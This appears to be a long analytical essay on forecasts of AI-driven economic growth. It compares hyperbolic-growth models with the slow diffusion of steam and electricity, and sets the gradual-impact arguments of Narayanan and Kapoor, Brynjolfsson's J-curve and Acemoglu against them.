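An error in one rough population estimate can remove the acceleration. The standard atlas of historical population, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, gives about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. These figures imply growth of about 0.04% a year before AD 1 and 0.06% afterwards. If the true number for AD 1 were 50% higher, growth would be 0.04% before and 0.03% afterwards. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so some of their figures already reflect a theory of growth.

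Garfinkel also objects to the curve fit. If there had been no growth at all before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards, fitting Roodman's equation would still give a B above zero, because any lasting rise in growth counts as acceleration in the equation. Distinguishing a single rise from ongoing acceleration requires leaving out the Industrial Revolution and checking whether growth was already speeding up. Garfinkel fitted the curve to population from 10,000 BC onwards, adding the later estimates one by one, and could not distinguish B from zero until about 1750. Giving more weight to the figures that cover longer periods did produce an earlier acceleration, but it came mostly from one figure, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

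Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on a draft, agreed in his reply that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. But he pointed out that growth kept rising after 1500, the only period with decent data, and that three modes of constant growth fit those centuries very badly. A model with several separate jumps also has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He thought people took the model seriously largely because of a folk belief that the two revolutions were sudden.

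Christiano is right that growth rose gradually after 1500, but this also fits a single slow transition, which the British figures favour. Crafts and Mills estimate that British growth rose to a peak in 1857 and then slowed, which hyperbolic growth cannot do. The data aren't good enough to show whether growth was accelerating before 1500, so the long-run curves are weak evidence for a date such as 2047, though the mechanism behind them may still be right.

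### Why the feedback stopped and how AI could restart it

Tom Davidson, who worked at the same foundation as Roodman, asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He used the feedback between people and ideas to explain why growth sped up and why it then stopped speeding up. In the distant past, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in the industrial countries had fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people and the feedback loop broke.

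The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson explains this by arguing that good ideas get harder to find, so exponential growth in the number of researchers over the last 80 years has produced only a constant growth rate. The same theory predicts that growth in income per person will slow if population growth slows further and nothing replaces the missing researchers.

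Roodman was less satisfied with this account. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. If the number of people determines how fast new ideas appear, growth in income per person should have slowed. He thought economists had no explanation for steady growth as natural as the one they have for acceleration.

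AI would close the gap in the loop if it could do what workers do. Economists usually write the output of a modern economy as:

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

K is capital, meaning machines and buildings, L is labour, and a is capital's weight, about one-third. Owners can use output to build more machines but not to create more workers. Doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by only about 26%. Each further round of investment adds less, so long-run growth depends on technology and the number of workers.

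If AI systems and robots can do everything workers do, people can buy labour with output in the same way they buy machines. Call the whole stock of machines, computers and robots N. Doubling N now doubles output, so Y = A · N. If the economy invests a share s of its output, then:

growth rate = s · A − the rate at which equipment wears out

With AI workers, the economy's growth rate would depend on the level of technology, A. An invention that would raise only the level of output in today's economy would therefore raise the growth rate permanently. Since AI systems would also do the research, A would keep rising, and so would the growth rate.

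Davidson reached this result in two ways. The first uses the long history of people and ideas, with AI systems taking the place of the extra people. The second takes ordinary models of recent growth and changes one assumption, so that capital can replace labour very effectively. Most of these models then predict explosive growth. The second way uses no figures from before 1900, so Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient data does not apply to it. It depends on the changed assumption being true and on nothing else holding the economy back.

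A common objection is that diminishing returns to research would stop the process. Roodman's model can show how severe they would have to be. In it, a number φ is zero when the same spending always buys the same improvement in technology and negative when each advance makes the next one harder. With his illustrative figures, if output feeds back into every input, the economy either collapses or explodes unless φ is below −9. He estimated φ at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015. So ideas could become much harder to find and growth would still speed up, provided that output can buy more of everything else.

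Even then, explosive growth is not guaranteed. If an economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its equipment to wear every year, it can grow by 30% a year only if its equipment produces output worth its own cost in about seven months. If the economy invested half its output, this could take about 17 months. Today's capital stock takes roughly three years, with human workers operating it. Proponents expect AI workers to be cheap enough to close the gap, but that depends on the cost of chips, power and robots, which growth models can't establish.

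### How confident the proponents are

Davidson's third reason for taking explosive growth seriously, which he called the "ignorance story", does not depend on a mechanism. He argued that growth has risen greatly over history, that nobody fully understands why, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise. He placed this between a "standard story", in which output per person in the leading economies keeps growing by about 2% a year, and an "explosive growth story" based on the long acceleration. In the series he used, world growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extrapolating this pattern gives 30% growth within decades. He would rely more on the standard story for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the explosive one for longer periods.

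The ignorance story holds up against Garfinkel's criticism, which in a way strengthens it, because the story is most convincing when the past is unclear. But it supports only the conclusion that one shouldn't rule out explosive growth. It gives no reason to expect a tenfold rise rather than a twofold one, and it would have applied equally well in 1950, after which no such rise followed.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", and thought stagnation highly plausible too. He was partly checking the work of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year and put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson decided that economics gave no strong reasons to reject such numbers.

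Other experts expected much slower growth. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson had the impression that these experts did not specialise in such forecasts. He also noted that the organisers had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century and had not asked about explosive growth.

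Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu made much the same case but paid more attention to what might block explosive growth. They named three sources of faster growth. An AI workforce would bring back the increasing returns that ended when births fell. That workforce could also expand very quickly. And if firms automated a large share of tasks within a short time, the one-time rise in output could give a decade of extreme growth without any lasting change in the growth rate. After going through nine counterarguments, they judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but did not think high confidence was warranted.

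Proponents have since turned from whether this could happen to how it would happen. In 2025 Davidson and Rose Hadshar published *The Industrial Explosion* with Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They expected AI systems to direct human workers at first, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and fully automated factories could build copies of themselves about once a year. This one-year figure corresponds to the repayment time in the calculation above. It is an estimate of what engineers could achieve with present-day physical technology and unlimited skilled thinking, and nobody has yet built a factory that comes near it.

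### From land to labour

The newer findings about the Industrial Revolution suggest another argument, which doesn't rely on ancient population figures or a theory of invention. Coal and steam raised growth partly by making the economy less dependent on land, whose supply was fixed. Labour is a similar constraint today because its supply cannot grow quickly. If AI made the economy less dependent on human labour, growth would rise again, and it could do so without a great burst of invention.

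In both cases, an input that nobody can expand limits what the others can produce, and a new technology makes that input matter less. This shared cause makes the analogy stronger than a general likeness between two important technologies. In the equation for the modern economy, long-run growth in output per person equals productivity growth divided by labour's weight. This is because a technology that raises output also pays for more capital, which raises output again, and the effect is stronger when capital's weight is greater. The table quantifies the parallel, assuming a fixed population and productivity growth of 1% a year.

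| Labour's weight in production | Long-run growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 0.67, roughly as now | 1.5 |
| 0.36, the same proportional fall as land's between 1760 and 1860 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.03 | about 30 |

Land's weight fell by a little under half, and an equal fall for labour would not quite double the growth rate. To produce explosive growth through this change alone, AI would have to remove almost all of the economy's dependence on human work, a far larger reduction than coal made in its dependence on land. Proponents expect something close to that, and they also expect AI to speed up productivity growth. If productivity grew by 3% a year, a labour weight of 0.10 would be enough. But their expectation about labour comes from their view of AI, and the history of land contains no example of an economy escaping a constraint so completely.

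It may also be harder for an economy to reduce its dependence on labour than on land. Landowners' share of income could fall because people spent a smaller part of their money on food as they grew richer, but nearly everything people buy takes labour to produce. If AI made most goods cheap but left nursing, building or legal responsibility to humans, spending would shift towards what humans still do, and labour's share of income might stay high.

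The AI industry also needs people to design and make chips, build data centres and run power stations. The feedback loop is complete only if AI can do those jobs as well. Labour's share of income across this supply chain would therefore be a useful early sign of whether the parallel holds.

### How big another Industrial Revolution would be

People who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution can mean very different rates of growth, and some climate economists mean much slower growth than forecasters of explosive growth do. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. AI raises productivity growth and capital's share of income in the model. The paper calibrates two scenarios from published studies. In the modest one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows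 by about 2.1% a year from mid-century. In the "Industrial Revolution-like" one, growth reaches 4.1% in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI.

That is a rise of about 2.3 times, which Ye and colleagues describe as consistent with past industrial revolutions, though it is smaller than the British rise. It comes from the higher of their two scenarios. They call the growth in that scenario "explosive", but it would fall far short of Davidson's threshold.

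| Version of "another Industrial Revolution" | Growth multiplied by | Resulting growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, income per person in 2100 | 2.3 | 4.1% a year | 17 years |
| Britain's rise after 1760, applied to today's world output | about 4 | 12% a year | 6 years |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | about 10 | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Hanson's next mode | roughly 150 to 250 | millionfold or more in a year | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

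Only the British multiple in the table rests on measured growth in a single country over a period with reasonable records. The growth of world output gives the tenfold figure some historical basis, but that rise took well over a century and included the spread of industry to many countries. As a forecast for AI, the tenfold figure depends mainly on the argument that machines could replace nearly all human labour.

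## How long steam and electricity took to spread

Steam engines and electric motors both worked for decades before they had much effect on national productivity. Steam power was too expensive for most uses until engineers improved the engine, and electric motors were of limited use until factory owners changed the buildings and machines around them.

### From the mine pump to the steamship

Newcomen's engine of 1712 could pump water but could not turn a wheel smoothly. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, which raised the pump rods hanging from the other end. The weight of the rods then pulled the piston back up. Because the engine did work in only one direction, it moved in jerks that would have snapped the thread on a spinning machine. Some factory owners got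 round this by using an engine to pump water back up to the top of a waterwheel.

Newcomen's engine wasted heat because the cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder on every stroke. Watt saved coal by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. For engines that turned wheels, he made steam push the piston in both directions and used gears to convert the beam's movement into rotation. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) gives coal use per horsepower-hour as about 30 pounds for Newcomen's engine, 12.5 for Watt's, 5 for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 for the best engines of the early twentieth. (The paper labels these figures as per year, but they can only be per hour.)

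A mill owner on a good river still had little reason to buy a steam engine. Around Manchester, where coal was cheap, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Owners kept adding water power for decades. The table gives Crafts's figures for horsepower in Britain, which he takes from the historian John Kanefsky.

| Year | Steam | Water | Steam's share of all power, including wind |
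|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | just under half |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% |

Steam power did not match water power in Britain until 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent. That year, steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any. In American manufacturing, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s.

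Higher pressure made steam power cheap. Watt's engines used steam at little more than the pressure of the air. High-pressure steam pushes harder on the piston, so a smaller engine can do the same work. It also keeps pushing as it expands, which gets more work from the same coal. But high-pressure steam needs a boiler strong enough not to burst. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century, because the tin mines there paid a lot for coal. For textile mills, these engines became worth buying only after the invention of the stronger Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower then fell to about £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

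Steam transport had to wait for high-pressure engines because a locomotive carries its own engine, boiler and fuel, and Watt's engines were far too heavy for that. Richard Trevithick ran a high-pressure locomotive on a Welsh tramway in 1804, but it was still so heavy that it broke the iron rails. Once engineers had built lighter locomotives and stronger track, railways spread much faster than factory engines had. By the early 1850s, about twenty years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. In 1855, railway capital was worth 30% of a year's national output.

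A steamship had to carry enough coal to reach the next port that sold it, so it could carry less cargo. Steamers therefore did well on rivers and short sea crossings long before they could compete with sailing ships on long voyages. They became competitive on those voyages from the 1860s, when shipowners adopted compound engines, which burn much less coal because they use the same steam twice, in two cylinders. British steamship tonnage did not pass British sailing ship tonnage until the 1880s.

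### How much steam added to British growth

Growth accounting can estimate how much a single technology contributed to growth. The usual version divides growth in output per worker between extra capital and TFP. Crafts treats steam engines as a separate kind of capital and adds two effects:

steam's contribution = (steam's share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of national output

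The first part is the growth in steam power per worker. In a competitive market, an extra engine earns about as much as it adds to output. Steam engines earned 1.2% of national income between 1850 and 1870, so a 1% rise in steam power would have raised output by about 0.012%. Steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, which added about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

The second part covers the falling cost of steam power. In 1900 prices, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying that £3.9 saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, this adds about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

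Crafts applied the same method to railways. The table gives his results in percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

His figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831 and by 1.15% between 1831 and 1873. Steam therefore accounted for about a twentieth of the growth in the earlier period and a quarter in the later one. When steam's contribution peaked, most of it came from railways, which did not exist for the first half of the Industrial Revolution.

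Crafts puts steam's delay at about 80 years from Watt's patent. The published version of the paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts steam's greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The two figures are consistent, since the first gives a date of about 1850, when high-pressure engines were beginning to spread, and the second gives the end of the strongest period in the table.

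Growth accounting leaves out benefits that do not appear in the earnings of engines or the price of power. Crafts relies on earlier research that found these benefits to be negligible before 1850. All the main advances in textile machinery, for example, were first designed for other sources of power. The benefits may have been considerable later. The American Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power that suited larger factories, and steamships let countries specialise in what they produced best. Counting these benefits would probably make steam's contribution larger and more concentrated after 1850.

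The method can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have built something else, such as more watermills. It also covers only steam engines, not other uses of coal such as heating homes, baking bricks and smelting iron. Crafts's small estimates of steam's contribution before 1830 are therefore compatible with Bouscasse and colleagues' finding that the economy was escaping its dependence on land in the same period.

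Steam's contribution to productivity growth came late and was smaller than that of computers and telecommunications. Crafts cites estimates that computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, almost twice as much as steam did at its peak. Economists in those years were puzzled that the effect of computers did not show up in the productivity statistics, but Crafts suggested that the real puzzle might be why people had expected so much.

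### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but the way they distributed power changed much more slowly. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory. A steam engine or waterwheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and pulleys and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was working, and friction used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the main engine failed, the whole factory stopped.

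Owners had good reason to replace only the steam engine with an electric motor at first, because the shafts and belts were already in place and workers knew how to maintain them. In some textile mills a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms. Motors gave cleaner and steadier power, which mattered in printing and textiles, but large factories could usually get power more cheaply from their own steam engines. One shoe factory in Maine still used motors to turn line shafts in 1962.

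During the 1890s some owners began to use "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. Managers could stop one department without stopping the others, and put departments in separate wings that would have been hard to reach with a central shaft.

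Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was only 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving would have lowered total costs by less than 1%.

Much larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners no longer had to arrange machines around shafts, so they could put them in the order of production. Cranes could move overhead where the shafts and belts had been. The factory was also brighter and cleaner, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room.

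F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported in 1901 that manufacturers who switched to electric drive often produced 20–30% more output with the same floor space, machines and workers. His evidence came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and manufacturers who had gained little had less reason to speak. Even so, the gains he reported were far larger than any possible saving on fuel.

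Unit drive also had a disadvantage, since it could need five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each machine's motor had to be strong enough for its heaviest work, while a motor driving a group could be smaller than the separate motors combined because the machines rarely all worked hard at once. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it hard to say which method was better without knowing a factory's exact conditions.

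### Why factories took so long to change

In 1899, according to David, electric motors provided under 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Devine puts electric motors' share of factory power at about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Many engineers expected unit drive to win by 1904, but it did not become the most common form of electric drive until after the First World War.

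According to David, the greatest savings came from new buildings, which were usually on one floor and lighter because their walls and ceilings did not have to hold heavy shafts. In slow-growing industries, owners put up such buildings only as the old ones wore out. Architects and engineers also had to work out designs one site at a time, so knowledge of how to design them spread at about the pace of construction.

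The machines also had to change, because toolmakers had designed them for belts. In 1904 even the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only about 30% of their models for unit drive.

Cheap electricity from power companies came later still. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, date the fall in its price to 1914–1917, after regional companies had built larger power stations and longer transmission lines. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they were buying the electricity for 57% of it. Power companies also helped customers switch. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

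*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, treated delays in adopting electricity as evidence that improvements in power transmission and financial markets were important. This suggests that some owners who wanted to electrify could not get the power or the money.

Devine contrasts electrification with the earlier change from water to steam, which did not require owners to redesign their factories. They chose steam mainly for its cost, or because it worked where and when water power did not. Steam therefore spread slowly because an expensive machine improved slowly, while electricity was also delayed by the time people took to reorganise their work. The two delays look alike in the figures, but only electricity's is evidence that reorganising takes decades.

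### The productivity surge of the 1920s

TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years before 1919, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, he compared industries and found that TFP growth rose more in those that had installed more secondary motors (motors that run on electricity made by another machine). He estimated that this relation accounted for about half of the acceleration, or roughly 2.5 of the 5 percentage points.

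A comparison between industries can't show that the motors caused the gain. Fast-growing industries built more new factories, and new factories in the 1920s had other improvements besides electric motors, such as better machinery and assembly lines. The North Carolina study gives more direct evidence because it compares individual manufacturers. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Average wages rose too, though skilled workers gained more and workers as a whole received a smaller share of income.

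David and Wright thought a change in the labour market explained part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the war, and Congress restricted it in the 1920s. After 1920 real hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. Both changes made it easier to run a factory in which one careless worker could hold up the whole flow of production.

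Economists still disagree about how much electricity mattered. David and Wright found that TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 manufacturing groups, and took this as a sign of common causes, electricity above all. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* also finds that TFP growth was spread across many sectors between 1899 and 1941, but attributes it to many separate sources of innovation rather than one dominant technology such as electricity. Rising wages and a building boom also affected most industries at once, so widespread growth alone is weak evidence for electricity.

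The surge looks different in the figures for total output. The table gives yearly growth rates in American manufacturing, calculated from index numbers that Devine takes from the economist John Kendrick.

| Decade | Output | Hours worked | Capital | Output per hour | Electric share of factory power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 1.4% | under 5% |
| 1899–1909 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 25% |
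| 1909–1919 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 53% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.1% | −0.5% | 0.7% | 5.6% | 78% |

Manufacturing output grew only a little faster in the 1920s than before, and more slowly than in the 1880s, when it grew by about 6% a year. But manufacturers made 64% more goods with fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. Late gains from a technology can therefore be very large, though these could not be seen in the statistics of 1910, when the technology was already about thirty years old.

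These gains did not produce a growth break like the one in Britain after 1760. Manufacturing TFP rose by 76% over the decade, but manufacturing was only part of the American economy, and TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by 22%, or about 2% a year. The best case for a longer effect is David and Wright's view that the 1920s began a period of fast productivity growth that lasted into the 1970s. But productivity growth then slowed, and the long-run American growth rate stayed near 2% a year.

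### Adoption lags in many countries

Steam in Britain and electricity in America are only two cases. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely between countries and technologies, but was shorter for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization study, later extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent ones in computing and energy. It found an average lag of 41 years and also concluded that lags had shortened.

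Records of when a country first used a technology are often missing, so economists estimate the lag from the curve of how the technology's use grew there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, explains that the curves for different countries have much the same shape but different positions. If one country's curve lies 30 years to the right of another's, it adopted the technology about 30 years later. If the curve also lies lower, the country uses the technology less intensively even after the technology has had the same time to spread.

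The lag between countries has shortened greatly in some cases. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships lies 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for computers lies only 11 years behind that of the United States. But *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* concludes that the gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries has widened even as the gap in arrival times has narrowed. In the World Intellectual Property Organization study, developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A technology's early arrival is therefore a poor guide to how soon a country will get its full benefit.

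The averages of 41 and 45 years also include many poor countries that adopted technologies long after the richest countries did, so they overstate how long adoption takes where a technology first appears. They do not measure when productivity rose. The samples include only technologies important enough for governments to have kept figures on them, and leave out the many inventions that never spread.

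The length of a delay also depends on which invention one counts from. If steam began to matter around 1850, it took about 80 years from Watt's patent, but almost 140 from Newcomen's engine. Electricity took about 40 years from the first power stations in 1881 to the surge of the 1920s, but less than 30 from 1892, when Westinghouse began selling the cheap, sturdy alternating-current motors that factories later used for unit drive. The delay was shorter for electricity than for steam whichever starting dates are used.

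## From slow electrification to forecasts of gradual AI impact

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and don't expect technical progress to change that. In the September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. Their reasons concern what happens after a technology works, and their main historical example is the electrification of factories.

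### The argument in steps

In *AI as Normal Technology* they set out to state a worldview and did not try to prove a proposition. Still, one can reconstruct the economic part of it as an argument:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it in their work, and better AI in a laboratory changes nothing until then.
2. Four stages lead from a new capability to its full economic effect: invention, product development, early adoption and adaptation.
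3. Each stage has its own limit on speed. In the last two, the limit is how fast people, organisations and laws change.
4. Better AI does little to loosen the limits on the last two stages.
5. When factories electrified, adaptation took decades.
6. AI requires adaptation of a similar kind.
7. AI's full effects will therefore take decades, even if its capabilities advance quickly.

In his World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave an example and a measure of progress for each stage.

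| Stage | Example | Measure | Main limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Models are unreliable, and developers must learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
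| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

A model that passes the bar exam may be of little help to lawyers because, as Narayanan points out, they don't answer exam questions all day. Developers need experience from real use to make the model reliable enough to be a product. A company developing self-driving cars, for example, has to put cars on the road to find out what goes wrong, but it can safely put many there only once they drive well. Slow adoption therefore slows product development too.

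Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adaptation takes the longest, and gave business software as an example. A company now writes a program once and sells it to thousands of clients, who adjust their work to fit it. If AI could build complex software from a short description, developers could instead make a separate program for each client, or even each employee. He expected that change to take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI improves.

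He uses electrification as the model for the adaptation stage, because factories made their large gains only after owners had reorganised production.

The first four steps of the argument support the conclusion that there will be a delay, but they don't show whether it will last three years or thirty. The estimate of decades comes from steps 5 and 6, so it depends on how closely AI resembles electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

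### Why better AI would not remove the delay

Software engineering, the occupation in which AI has spread fastest, illustrates step 4 most clearly. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divided the work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility if it fails. He said that AI already writes most of the code, but that the number of software engineers is still growing and the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved.

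Suppose writing code takes a third of an engineer's time on a project, and deciding what to build and delivering it take the rest. If AI wrote all the code instantly and the other work took as long as before, the engineer would finish each project in two-thirds of the time and could complete 50% more projects in a year. An AI ten times better at writing code would add nothing further, because only help with deciding or delivering could save more time.

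Narayanan and Kapoor think earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of most jobs that were easy to speed up, so the parts that remain slow often depend on rules or on agreement between many people. Their guide cites air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the problems with keeping it are obvious. In law, the difficulty is competition between opposing sides. If both use AI to write more, each has more to read and answer, and their clients may be no better off.

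They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. Such systems would improve their own abilities, but would still need permission to treat patients, customers willing to rely on them, and somebody to take the blame. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell wrote that nobody can speed up this kind of change by buying more chips.

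In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. An August 2026 essay of theirs, listed in *At a glance*, covers two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Their forecast doesn't depend on this, because they think the bottlenecks lie outside the AI. But in a footnote to the guide they accept that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives. If every important bottleneck lay outside AI systems, self-improvement wouldn't make the thesis more likely to be wrong, so the footnote suggests that a sufficiently capable system might overcome some of them.

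Mounk pressed Narayanan on this point, arguing that AI may learn to decide which problems are worth solving and to test its own code, and that new companies built around AI may need far less human approval than existing ones. Narayanan called the question a key point of disagreement with critics who share his view of the timing but eventually expect a larger transformation.

Some bottlenecks also exist because people want them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external to the systems, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A rule that a doctor must sign each diagnosis slows the use of AI only as long as people keep it. A country or company willing to accept more errors could move faster. The argument for gradual impact is therefore stronger for medicine and law than for work whose results are easy to check and whose failures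 do little harm.

Their later essays apply the argument to particular fields, including legal services in February 2026 and software engineering in June 2026. They are also expanding the original essay into a book. As of 2025, they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

### How hidden investment distorts productivity figures

Economists have their own explanations for why a powerful technology may do little for productivity at first. One is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out in a 2021 paper of that name. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to redesign their work, retrain staff and develop new products. This spending is investment because it pays off later, but national accounts mostly leave it out. They count the staff who do the redesign as an input, but don't count the improved organisation as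 an output.

A firm with 100 workers shows the effect.

| Period | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the firm | Goods produced | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Three years of redesign | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

During the redesign the firm seems to be 10% less productive, although its workers are producing as much as before if one counts the new organisation as part of their output. Afterwards the firm looks more productive than it is, because some of the 15 extra goods are a return on the thirty worker-years spent on redesign, which no statistician recorded as capital. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. For a whole economy:

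measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (growth of hidden investment × its size relative to output) + (growth of hidden capital × its share of income)

Early on, hidden investment grows fast while there is little hidden capital, so the correction for investment is larger than the correction for capital. Later, the reverse is true. If both settle into steady growth, the errors can cancel out.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the hidden investment from firms' stock market values, reasoning that investors pay for a firm's organisation as well as its equipment. When they included the hidden investment that goes with computers and software, their estimate of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

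A J-curve may explain part of what David and Wright call the "productivity pause" in American industry before the 1920s. David imagined someone remarking in 1900 that dynamos could be seen "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". But the hidden investment behind a J-curve can't be the whole explanation, because most factories had barely begun to electrify by 1900.

The J-curve weakens one argument against large effects from AI, since poor productivity figures may only mean that firms are still investing. By itself, it does not support a delay of decades, because it does not predict how long the dip will last or how large the later rise will be. A proponent of explosive growth could therefore accept it too. It is also hard to refute while the dip continues, because the figures would look similar for years if AI were not very useful.

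### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the size of AI's effect directly in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treated production as a large number of tasks and used a result known as Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, then for small changes:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's output that comes from those tasks × average cost saving in them

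He built up each part from earlier studies. Tasks that AI could do or help with made up about 19.9% of the economy. He took from a study of computer vision that using AI would be profitable within ten years in about 23% of them, which leaves 4.6%. Experiments with customer-support staff and with writers suggested an average saving in labour costs of 27%. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. The result is:

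0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

This is a rise in TFP of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought that might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and whose results are easy to judge. When he allowed for harder tasks, the gain fell below 0.53%. Total output would rise by about 1%, because firms would also invest in extra capital.

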